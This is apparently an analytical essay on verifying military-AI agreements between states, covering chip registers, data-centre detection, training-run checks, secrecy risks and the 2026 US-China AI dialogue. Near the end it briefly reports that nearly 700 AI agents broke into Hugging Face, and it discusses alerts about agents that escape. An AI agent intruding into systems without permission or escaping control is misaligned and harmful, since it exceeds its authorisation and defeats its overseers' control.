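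The best independent evidence on new chips comes from the few companies that make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three companies make the high-speed memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could follow chips from these factories to their buyers. They could also compare a state's register with the sellers' records, just as anyone can compare what exporters and importers report to the UN Register.

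This check is weaker for a country that makes its own chips, as China increasingly does. It also favors Washington, which can probably learn more about Chinese purchases than Beijing can about American ones, because an American company designs most AI chips. Scher and colleagues suggest that foreign inspectors could check samples of sales records, which would help Beijing if the companies kept honest records.

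Existing chips are a bigger problem. Koopmanschap and Barten use figures from Epoch AI, a research institute, which put the world total at 20.2 million AI chips and traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. They think investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million, or 5 percent of the total, untraced. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, a wide range that reflects how little outsiders know.

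Inspectors could check registered chips quite well at declared sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, an earlier MIRI report (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), proposes that they look for a random sample of the registered chips. If 3 percent of the chips on a register were missing, inspectors who checked 100 serial numbers chosen at random from the whole register would have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing chip (1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰). But the 100 chips might be spread across dozens of sites, and the sample would not detect chips that the owner had never registered.

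*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates inspections as usable now, but notes that they take a lot of labour and do not provide continuous monitoring. A less intrusive method is to measure how long a chip takes to answer servers at known locations, which gives the maximum distance it could be from each one. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) still describes this method as novel. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips are secure enough to stop a capable state from faking the answers.

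### Data centres

A data centre is easier to find than a chip because it can't move. A declaration of its location should stay accurate for years, but the owner can replace or repurpose the chips inside within days.

A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs a lot of cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test of software that looks for data centres in satellite images. The software found every site above 10 megawatts in the sample and missed all four below that size. Smaller sites look more like ordinary commercial buildings from above. The sample was small, and intelligence agencies may do better than public researchers, but the test did not involve a government that was trying to hide anything. Koopmanschap and Barten think outsiders could not rule out a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if a government tried to hide it.

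A 2023 estimate put the number of data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide at between 335 and 1,325. At New START's rate of 18 inspections a year, one team would take 19 to 74 years to visit them all. Inspectors would therefore have to use other evidence to decide where to go, or carry out far more inspections a year than they did under New START. Including smaller data centres would make the task much harder, since an estimated 10,000 to 30,000 were above 0.1 megawatts.

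Satellite images rarely show whether a site does military work, since armed forces can use the same kinds of building as commercial companies and can also rent computing from them. The MIRI draft treaty would let states give foreign inspectors less physical access to sensitive sites and use more automated monitoring there. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this could hurt the agreement if some states thought it unfair. Physical checks would also be weakest at the sites that rivals cared about most. For this reason, Scher and Thiergart recommend keeping AI data centres out of sensitive military facilities, but a state whose armed forces already run data centres there would have to move them.

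### The dispute over chips and data centres

Researchers disagree about whether verification should focus on chips or on the data centres that house them. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) treats unauthorised training and unauthorised data centres as the two main violations to detect. Five of its ten methods need no permission from the suspected state: remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence.

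Scher and Thiergart argue that it is better to track chips than to search for large data centres. Distributed training lets several data centres work on the same model. As it improves, a large training run needs fewer chips in any one place, so a search for huge buildings could miss it. They add that most data centres have nothing to do with AI. In 2024, over 80 percent of the industry's electricity went to other work, and some sites ran classified government networks that no state would want foreigners to inspect. Chips also come from fewer than 20 fabrication plants, so there are far fewer places to watch.

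The case for counting data centres is strongest for chips that left the factory before tracking began, because nobody can now trace them from the production line. A single lost chip looks much like any other computer part, but hundreds of thousands of chips in one place use as much power as a small city.

Scher and Thiergart recommend both approaches. START also combined them, listing both missiles and bases. Which approach deserves more effort depends on the size of violation that matters. Scher and Thiergart think a search for buildings might be enough if only clusters with more than 50,000 chips were dangerous. It would not be enough if 5,000 chips at each of several sites were dangerous.

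Koopmanschap and Barten expect that as the number of chips needed for a violation falls, chip tracking will keep working but searches for hidden sites will become much harder. If a treaty brought every new chip under monitoring, however, verifiers would need to search for hidden chips only once, at the start. This is a good reason to begin tracking production early, even before states agree on any limits.

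### What the proposals rely on

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for verifying AI agreements. The table shows how many use each main kind of evidence. The last column gives the smallest cluster for which Scher and colleagues rate the closest matching method "very useful" between states.

| Evidence | Proposals that use it | Smallest cluster, in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Register of chips and their locations | 7 of 8 | 16 |
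| On-site inspectors | 7 of 8 | 100 |
| Tracking of chip production and sales | 6 of 8 | 16 |
| Satellite images | 6 of 8 | 10,000 |
| Power consumption | 5 of 8 | 10,000 |
| Whistleblowers | 5 of 8 | 16 |

The similarity of the proposals is only modest evidence that they are right, because two of the eight come from MIRI and some researchers worked on more than one. The ratings in the last column are judgements rather than test results. A register may be useful for a cluster of any size, but it is the state's own declaration, so a rival needs some of the other evidence to know whether the register is complete.

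The table also shows that satellites and power records, the main tools a state can use without its rival's help, work poorly on clusters smaller than about 10,000 H100-equivalents. For those clusters, verifiers depend mostly on sales records, inspections and people willing to talk, all of which a rival government can restrict.

### What a 3 percent error would mean

In the first New START exchange, Russia declared 521 deployed missiles and bombers. If that figure had been 3 percent too low, Russia would have had about 16 more. At the declared average of about three warheads each, the undeclared missiles and bombers would have carried fewer than 50 warheads, about 3 percent of the number declared.

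Now assume that a state has 2 million AI chips and also undercounts them by 3 percent. That leaves 60,000 undeclared chips. Assume too that each performs 4×10¹⁴ useful operations a second, or about 40 percent of an H100's maximum speed. In 100 days, which is 8.64 million seconds, they could perform

60,000 × 4×10¹⁴ × 8.64×10⁶ ≈ 2×10²⁶ FLOP

The stock, error rate and speed are illustrative assumptions. The result is close to the largest public estimates of training compute for models trained in 2025, and is 200 times the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, above which training would be banned.

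Koopmanschap and Barten use a world total of 20.2 million chips, about ten times a stock of 2 million. An undercount of 3 percent would miss 60,000 chips in the smaller stock and about 606,000 in the world total. The 606,000 chips could perform 2×10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days. Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared limit the size of a training run. A run on 60,000 chips could exceed two of those limits, and a run on 606,000 could exceed all four.

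The two errors differ because chips can work together to train a model, which is easy to copy. Hiding 16 missiles gives a state only those 16 missiles, but 60,000 hidden chips could train a powerful model. The state could then run copies of it on its 1.94 million declared chips, unless someone was checking what those chips did.

A single site holding all 60,000 hidden chips would draw about 60 megawatts, and satellites would probably spot it. Spreading the chips out would make them harder to find. Even if they stayed hidden, a rival with 2 million chips of its own could still train a much larger model than one trained on the hidden chips. A 3 percent error would therefore matter much less for an agreement meant to keep two states roughly equal than for one that bans any model above a certain size.

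A hidden stock of chips also becomes more dangerous over time, even if it doesn't grow. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of performance by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, work that takes 60,000 chips today would take 20,000 next year. Missile counts had no equivalent problem, because warheads did not become more powerful at anything like that rate.

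### Training runs

A training run is the process that creates or improves an AI model. Its size in FLOP is the number of chips multiplied by their speed and the time they run. Under the MIRI draft, a state would have to report any run above 10²² FLOP before the run began and hand over the code, the training data and an estimate of the run's size. That estimate could become wrong if the developer extended the run.

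The same chips in the same building can train a translation program or a targeting system. The two training runs differ in their data and purpose, neither of which is visible from outside. So inspectors would need much more access to check a training run than to count chips.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, separates declarations of who owns chips from declarations of what the owners do with them. It gives a verifier four things to confirm: that declarations of use are accurate, that the declared uses follow the rules, that declared chips have no other large uses, and that there are no large undeclared clusters. A cheat would exploit whichever of these the verifier checked least well, so good monitoring at known sites would not make up for a poor search for hidden ones.

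They propose six layers of verification. Each layer is a set of methods that could in principle cover all four tasks on its own.

| Layer | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The chips record their own activity | The verifier has to trust the chips, and the owner may have to replace insecure ones |
| Network taps | Devices copy the data that passes between chips, to compare with the declaration | The strongest versions need new hardware |
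| Sensors | Meters measure power use, and trusted computers repeat parts of the declared work | Technical problems remain unsolved |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff | Depends on how well people can lie |
| National intelligence | Agencies spy on the other state | Hard for a third party to verify |

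With the sensors, a verifier could account for how a site's chips are used. A site with 10,000 chips has 240,000 chip-hours available each day. The verifier would confirm the declared work by repeating samples of it. If that work uses nearly all the chip-hours, too few remain for a large secret run.

Baker and colleagues chose to keep accounts of chips because the alternatives are harder to track. Electricity has many uses besides AI, and data and algorithms take up very little physical space. The paper treats satellite images only as a supplement to its six layers of verification, because knowing where a data centre is does not reveal what it does.

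The three technical layers are not ready, and Baker and colleagues expect that cheaters could get around them until researchers make substantial progress. The three that depend on people could start sooner, but nobody knows how well they would work against a government that chose its staff for loyalty. So the six layers are more a research plan than a working system. But they fail for different reasons, so a power meter might still reveal cheating by a state that had bribed or frightened every whistleblower.

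Even complete checks on known chips would miss some AI work. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers a rule that inspectors look for new methods in training runs. A state could still develop better algorithms at a small secret site, but the rule could stop it from using them on monitored chips. Under most plausible agreements, these would include the chips in the largest data centres.

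### Models and their copies

A trained model is a file of numbers called weights. Anyone with access to the file can easily copy it, and each copy works as well as the original. A state could truthfully declare 20 copies of a military model in the morning and have 2,000 by the afternoon. Satellites could not detect a copy stored on a disk, and an inspector who found one could not tell how many others existed.

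Counting versions instead of copies doesn't solve the problem. A developer can retrain a declared model on new data or change the software around it, which may give it new abilities. The MIRI draft treats further training as a new event with its own limit of 10²³ FLOP, but smaller changes can still matter.

Models would be easier to count if developers kept their weights inside a few well-guarded data centres. Scher and Thiergart consider this promising but warn that security good enough to stop the most capable states could take many years to develop. This approach also can't help with models whose weights developers have already published, since anyone may have a copy and the smallest models can run on a laptop.

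The usual proposal is to limit hardware instead. Every copy of a model needs chips to run on, so a cap on chips also caps how many copies can work at once and the size of new models that a state can train. A chip limit would count what a state could do rather than what it was doing, much as START I counted a fixed number of warheads for each type of missile.

This is a reasonable answer for the largest models, which need thousands of chips to train, but a poor one for small models, which Baker and colleagues note may be enough for narrow military uses. Their scheme covers only work that uses thousands of chips for several months. A cap low enough to prevent every dangerous military model would probably also stop much ordinary civilian computing.

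### Fielded military systems

Many people take "military AI" to mean weapons that armed forces already use, such as drones that find targets by themselves. States can count the drones. The UN Register already covers transfers of uncrewed combat aircraft, and a satellite can photograph large ones on an airfield. But two drones of the same type can look identical even if only one needs a human operator to choose each target.

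The AI in such a system can also change without any change to the vehicle. An air force could declare 100 drones that only follow a human's instructions, then install new software on all of them overnight. The declared number would still be correct, but a rival could no longer use the declaration to judge what the drones can do.

The closest precedent is the dispute over the American bombers converted under New START. Software would make such a dispute harder to settle, because an engineer can reverse a software change faster than a change to a bomber and leave nothing for an inspector to see. A government could demonstrate a drone to visitors, but they would learn only what the software did that day. Exercises and captured weapons provide some independent evidence, although weapons are usually captured only after a war has begun.

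A chip register would also miss most of these weapons. The computer in a drone is probably far below the MIRI draft's threshold of 16 H100-equivalents, even if the model it runs was trained in a large data centre.

In November 2026, China, Russia and the United States were discussing a commitment to restrict AI in nuclear arsenals. Counting would not help verify this commitment either, because it concerns what software does inside a command system. Each government could publish an accurate list of its missiles and chips without showing whether it had kept the commitment.

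### Spending

Money is easy to count, but governments would first have to agree on which spending counts as AI. An army may buy AI as part of a new aircraft, rent it from a cloud company or receive it from a civilian research agency. On the UN's simplified form for military spending, a state could report all of this under procurement, operations and research without identifying any of it as AI. Annual reporting is also slow, so a state that bought chips in January might not report the purchase until the spring of the following year.

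Outsiders can check some of the spending by reading public budgets and the accounts of chip companies. Wasil and colleagues suggest that governments could also look for unusually large purchases in customs and banking data. These records are most useful when the seller is abroad or publishes its accounts, and least useful when a state buys from secretive domestic suppliers.

Even an honestly reported total of military spending would be too coarse to reveal a large purchase of chips. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 each, the 60,000 chips in the earlier example would cost about $1.9 billion, not counting buildings and electricity. That is about 0.1 percent of what the United States, China and Russia together spent on their militaries that year. Australia's report to the UN listed a much larger share of its military spending under "other".

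## Whether rivals would accept declaring military AI

A government could count its AI chips and large data centres reasonably well, and its rivals could check part of the count, but it might still refuse to share the figures. Its willingness would depend on what a declaration revealed, whether the other side disclosed as much, what the data were for and who could see them.

### The argument from nuclear bases

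In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), Mauricio Baker argues that states could manage the loss of secrecy. He did most of this research as a contractor with OpenAI's policy team and was later the lead author of the RAND paper on six layers of verification. He considers rules on training large models, which inspectors would check using mechanisms built into the chips, such as a tamper-evident log of the chips' activity.

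He expects chip owners to object to disclosing where their chips are, to letting inspectors examine them, and to buying chips with monitoring features. For each objection, he asks whether a nuclear verification system worked despite a similar or greater difficulty. If one did, he calls the difficulty manageable.

The locations of data centres pass this test easily. Nearly all states told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) where their nuclear energy plants were, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Baker reasons that states could therefore disclose where their data centres are. States also let inspectors get close to secrets. They accepted cameras near centrifuges whose design was sensitive, and the New START parties let inspectors count warheads under soft covers.

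For inspections and monitoring features, the argument holds only if engineers first develop affordable ways to check a chip without exposing its data. Baker calls this a tall order, and his RAND paper two years later still found the methods unready. He also thinks states are less willing to pay for AI verification than for nuclear verification, because AI security has been a lower priority, though he expects this could change.

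The lists of bases are a weaker precedent for declaring data centres than they seem, because satellites had photographed the bases for years before START I and the lists revealed little. Both countries also kept missile submarines at sea, which an attacker could not find from a list of bases. Data centres stay in one place, so a list of every large one would give an enemy the locations of most of the computing power that a country could use to train a large model, although copies of finished models stored elsewhere would survive an attack.

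### The argument that assurance gives secrets away

Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, is much less confident that engineers can separate proof of compliance from military secrets. His War on the Rocks article *Proving the Negative* (2026) describes a hypothetical agreement in which the United States and China declare any training run above a certain size before it starts. A jointly run office would compare reports of chip use with inventories and ask for access if something looked wrong.

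To check whether a run had stayed below the threshold, the office might ask how many chips a site had, how they were connected and how busy they were. A rival could learn from the answers how fast the other country could mobilise its computing power, where the bottlenecks were and which sites did national security work.

Even very narrow reports could reveal more than intended. If a laboratory confirmed every few days that it was within the rules, the timing of the confirmations might show how often it ran experiments. A rival could combine this information with satellite images, job advertisements and power records. It could also store the data and analyse it years later with better AI, so the state supplying the data would have to guess what future systems could work out from it.

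Daley thinks these problems would reinforce one another. A government that fears spying would share less data, leaving its rival less certain. Opponents of the agreement in the rival country would then use that uncertainty to demand more access, which would make the first government fear spying more.

He takes his historical example from the test ban talks of 1963. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, had proposed three on-site inspections a year, and the United States asked for seven. Seismologists could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, and they could not say how much doubt a government should tolerate. Underground tests were the ones that needed inspections, and the treaty signed that year left them out.

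The loop is plausible but not inevitable. The INF negotiators escaped it by narrowing their inspections and using a scanner that showed only part of each missile. Daley wants a similar safeguard for AI, which he calls filterability, meaning that the inspected state should be able to confirm what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. He says whether this can work against a hostile government "remains conjecture", so he and Baker disagree mainly about how likely it is that the missing technology will be developed.

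### What a rival would learn from each kind of data

The risk varies widely between kinds of data, so a single answer about secrecy would be misleading. The judgements in the table are inferences from how a rival could use each item.

| Information | What a rival could do with it | Likely exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Location of a large data centre | Add it to a list of targets | Low if satellites have already found it, higher if the entry marks it as military |
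| National total of AI chips | Estimate how many large models the country could train and run | Moderate, and probably worse for China |
| Testing methods | Learn which dangers the owner looks for, and which it may overlook | Low to moderate |
| Test results for a military model | Learn what the model can do and where it fails | High |
| Weights | Run, copy and alter the model, and search it for weaknesses | Almost total |

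Declaring how many chips it has would be awkward for China because the United States is trying to limit China's supply. An honest total would help American officials estimate how many chips smugglers had brought in, and a register with serial numbers might help them find the smugglers.

American policy gives Beijing good reason to worry that Washington would use its declarations to restrict chip sales to China. The US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips again on 16 November 2026, three days before Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Under START, neither side could use the other's missile count to stop it from buying missile parts.

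Test results are riskier to declare because they may reveal a way to defeat a weapon. Suppose an army reports that its model recognises tanks in 97 percent of clear images but only 60 percent of images with snow. An enemy could use these figures to plan a winter attack, and they would not reassure anyone about the army's intentions. The enemy could not confirm the figures without running the model, so an army that wanted to seem weak could report falsely low ones.

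An enemy that had the model's weights could try thousands of camouflage patterns on its own computers until it found one that the model missed, instead of waiting for snow. No START exchange required anything comparable, since the parties declared how many warheads they had without sharing the designs. A state could reasonably refuse to hand over weights under any agreement, even if it had good relations with its rival.

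### Unequal holdings

In the first New START exchange, the United States declared only about 1.2 times as many warheads as Russia. The gap in AI computing is probably far wider. About 75 percent of the computing power in Epoch AI's early 2025 survey of AI supercomputers was in the United States and about 15 percent was in China, a ratio of 5 to 1. The survey covered perhaps a tenth to a fifth of the world's capacity, and both countries have built a great deal since, so the ratio is only a rough guide.

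American officials also describe a wide gap. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said in November 2026 that China was "probably many years behind" in building its own chips. He was defending American export controls at the time, so his estimate should be treated with some caution. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, believes the United States is ahead but that China is close enough to think it can catch up, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

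The same percentage error matters more to the side with fewer chips. If the United States had 10 million chips and China 2 million, an American undercount of 3 percent would hide 300,000 chips, or 15 percent of China's entire stock. A Chinese undercount of 3 percent would hide 60,000, or 0.6 percent of the American stock. To feel equally safe, China would therefore need American figures to be much more accurate than its own.

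States with very unequal armies accepted the same reporting duties under the Vienna Document, so inequality alone need not prevent an exchange. Daley's doubt concerns what each side hopes to gain from the race. Some nuclear agreements rested partly on both sides accepting that they were roughly equal and could destroy each other. If a large enough lead in AI lasts and decides the contest, the leader has little reason to warn its rival of what it is about to do, even if the rival would welcome the warning.

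Trump seems to see the race this way. The day after the summit, he told reporters, "But whoever wins SI wins," using his administration's name for AI, "super intelligence" (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*). His slogan is weak evidence of policy, and Bessent insisted that human control of major military operations had nothing to do with competition. That is harder to say of chip totals, which measure the competition directly.

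Daley thinks an exchange of warnings becomes plausible if both sides expect to keep developing AI, neither expects a small temporary lead to bring a lasting monopoly, and the harm from a panicked effort to catch up would outweigh the benefit of secrecy. A government might accept all this about today's models and still change its mind after one unexpected advance.

### Private owners and other countries

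The United States and Russia owned the missiles they declared, but companies own most of the world's AI chips and can rent them to armed forces. To declare these chips, a government would need a law requiring companies to report them, and it would be giving a foreign rival information that the companies also hide from one another. A declaration could therefore damage a company's business even if it did not harm national security.

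The nuclear industry had a similar worry when governments negotiated safeguards under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. States without nuclear weapons feared that inspections would put their companies at a disadvantage. The nuclear-weapon states eased this fear by volunteering their own commercial plants for inspection, and Baker cites a history that describes the offer as critical. In an AI exchange, Washington and Beijing could apply the same rules to all their companies above a certain size. This would help less with the fear that a competitor's government was reading the declarations.

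Rivals would also have to agree on who declares rented chips. If a Chinese company rents computing power in Malaysia from an American cloud provider, the chips could appear in three countries' declarations or in none. The November export rules covered such overseas data centres, so American officials evidently regard them as part of China's supply. An agreement could assign each site to the country where it is located, but China's declaration would then omit computing power that Chinese developers use.

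Daley accepts that his two-country agreement is a simplification, because a real one would need other countries with chips and cloud services to cooperate. Each extra party would make it harder to keep the data confidential, a complaint Russia made about the Vienna Document. It would also make rough equality harder to define. If three states had equal stocks, each would face two rivals with twice as many chips between them. China already objects to three-way nuclear reductions because its arsenal is the smallest, and Russia might make the same objection about chips.

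### What the data would be for

CFE inspectors could compare a count of tanks with a ceiling. But no agreement limits how many AI chips a country may own, so a country that received a rival's declaration of 2 million chips could not judge whether that was too many. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that Trump declared US opposition to "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence. He has also said that he and Xi both want moderate safety rules, so some agreement may be possible, though probably not a cap on chips.

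Even without agreed limits, exchanging data could correct bad estimates, such as NATO's undercount of Warsaw Pact tanks. A state may feel less need to rush if it learns that its rival has fewer chips than it feared, though it may feel more if the rival turns out to have more. A state that is far behind may also prefer its rival to stay uncertain, as Britain did between the world wars.

The data could also give warning of a sudden advance, which is what Daley wants them for. He concedes that an agreement to provide warning is weaker than a cap, but it lets both sides keep developing AI. The warning could come too late, however, because a 100-day training run could start the day after a six-monthly exchange and finish almost three months before the next one. Daley points out that detecting a run after the model exists and its owner has copied it provides information but not warning.

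Notifications would be more useful than a periodic data exchange. A state would have to report a large training run before it began, much as Russia had to report a missile before it left the factory. But the state receiving the notification would not learn what the model was for, and would have to decide whether to respond to what might be a translation program. Newer models can also gain abilities without a new training run to report, by using more computing power to answer each question.

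### Who would see the data

New START kept detailed data confidential between the two governments, which hid it from third countries and the public. In an AI exchange, the main concern would be the rival itself, because it could combine the data with everything else it knew. A rule against publication would not address that concern, but it would help ease companies' fears that competitors would see the declarations.

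Coe and Vaynman's idea of a third party that reports only whether each side is complying might help more. The IAEA handles large amounts of sensitive information on nuclear plants, and Baker quotes a 1998 IAEA report that found no substantiated case of unauthorised disclosure since 1970. The agency had an interest in saying so, but governments had apparently not complained either. Iraq is a less encouraging precedent, because the CIA infiltrated the inspection teams there. A new AI body would have to hire experts on advanced chips, and many of them would come from the countries and companies it was meant to monitor.

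### What governments have offered so far

The United States launched a *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* in 2023. Governments that endorse it promise, among other things, to test military AI, review its legality and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. They also promise to release appropriate information on how they carry out these measures, but each government decides what is appropriate, and the declaration does not call for a list of systems or chips. China and Russia did not endorse it in 2023.

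The UN General Assembly passed resolution 79/239 on military AI in December 2024, according to the United Nations' *Current developments in science and technology* (2025). The Assembly asked the Secretary-General for a report based on governments' views, which he has since delivered. A separate group of government experts, which must work by consensus, is drafting elements of a possible agreement on lethal autonomous weapons. These elements concern how states may build and use such weapons rather than how many they have.

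The same UN report notes that there is still no universally agreed definition of AI. A state can decline to use a weapon in a certain way without such a definition, but it cannot declare its AI systems without one. The report also mentions a directory, started in 2024, of government contacts for problems in cyberspace. The directory is a modest measure, but it does not require states to define or count anything.

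Most proposals from outside government are similarly modest. In a 2021 report for the Center for a New American Security, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre suggested that states agree on how autonomous vehicles should behave when they meet, along the lines of the 1972 US–Soviet agreement on incidents at sea. Daley wants agencies, laboratories and chip makers to test monitoring methods together before anyone negotiates a treaty. Scientists did this for the nuclear test ban, but it took two decades.

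The most important official step is the dialogue between Washington and Beijing. During Xi's state visit in September 2026, the two governments agreed to discuss the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents, according to *Urgent* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. The White House and the Chinese State Council published almost identical descriptions, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets side by side. The main difference is that the American text uses the term "super intelligence". *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) points out that the visit ended without a formal AI agreement.

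The dialogue grew out of trade talks led by Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng. China's commerce ministry said the two had held a first session and would hold the next before the end of November, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. Neither man is a defense official, which may suit a channel that deals largely with companies but makes the dialogue an unlikely place to exchange military data.

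Before the Shenzhen summit, the plan was for the United States and China to share testing methods and set up a direct alert channel for serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The two governments would still have to decide what to report. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that one likely trigger for an alert was an AI agent that broke into computers in either country without permission. In July, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the channel to focus on serious harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital.

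Triolo added that each government would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the channel's survival would depend on how well it protected sensitive information. An alert about an escaped agent might reveal which model the agent used and how it got out. But the other country may already be looking for the agent, so the sender reveals less than it would by volunteering a list of its systems. The sender also benefits immediately if the alert prevents retaliation.

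The presidents also reached an understanding on military AI in Shenzhen. Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". The first rule is broader, since a ship's defences may have to shoot down a missile automatically, which is a military decision but perhaps not a major action. The Chinese account was vaguer. Xinhua reported that Xi had called for AI to stay "under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

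VOA noted that the understanding does not appear in any written statement from the talks, and *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how it will work. Even a detailed version would not need a count of weapons or chips, because the understanding concerns who makes a decision.

None of these measures includes a data exchange on holdings. Sharing testing methods comes closest, since it could become a regular exchange of technical information. But a government can describe how it tests a model without saying how many models it has.

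### The smallest exchange that could work

An exchange on holdings that met all four conditions would have to be very limited. The United States and China could exchange confidential lists each year of the data centres on their territory that can draw more than 100 megawatts, enough to power about 100,000 H100s. Each entry would give the site's position to the nearest minute of latitude and longitude, as START did for missile silos, and its power supply in broad bands. Between lists, each government would notify the other when a new site of that size started operating.

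Each side's list would include any military site above the threshold without marking it as military, and would leave out chip types, serial numbers, owners and users. Satellites can already find sites this large, so neither side would reveal much, and each could check the other's list for omissions. Both sides would have to declare the same information, although the American list would probably be much longer. Each government could use the other's list to correct its estimates and notice a rapid expansion. The governments might agree to publish only the number of sites.

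The incident channel could run alongside the list and would probably be useful sooner. Its messages could stay separate from the annual exchange, so that a dispute over data centres would not stop warnings about escaped agents. The American and Russian agreement to notify each other of missile launches similarly survived the end of New START.

Such a list would be acceptable mainly because each side would learn so little from it. The hidden stock of 60,000 chips from the earlier example would draw about 60 megawatts and fall below the threshold even if it were all in one building. The list would not cover the software in drones or whether a human approves a strike, yet a government could present it as progress on military AI.

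Baker's history partly answers this question by showing that the strongest nuclear verification systems all grew out of weaker ones. IAEA safeguards began with research reactors and spread to whole countries, and American and Soviet inspectors checked intermediate-range missiles before strategic ones. The United States learned little from the SALT II data base, but 12 years later the two sides signed START I.

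An AI exchange may not have 12 years to improve. If better algorithms keep cutting the computation needed for a given result by a factor of three each year, in three years a site of about 4 megawatts could match a 100-megawatt site today. The largest sites would still be on the list and would still train the most capable models. But a model as capable as those that worried both governments when they signed could by then be trained in a building too small for the list, and probably too small for a satellite search to find.
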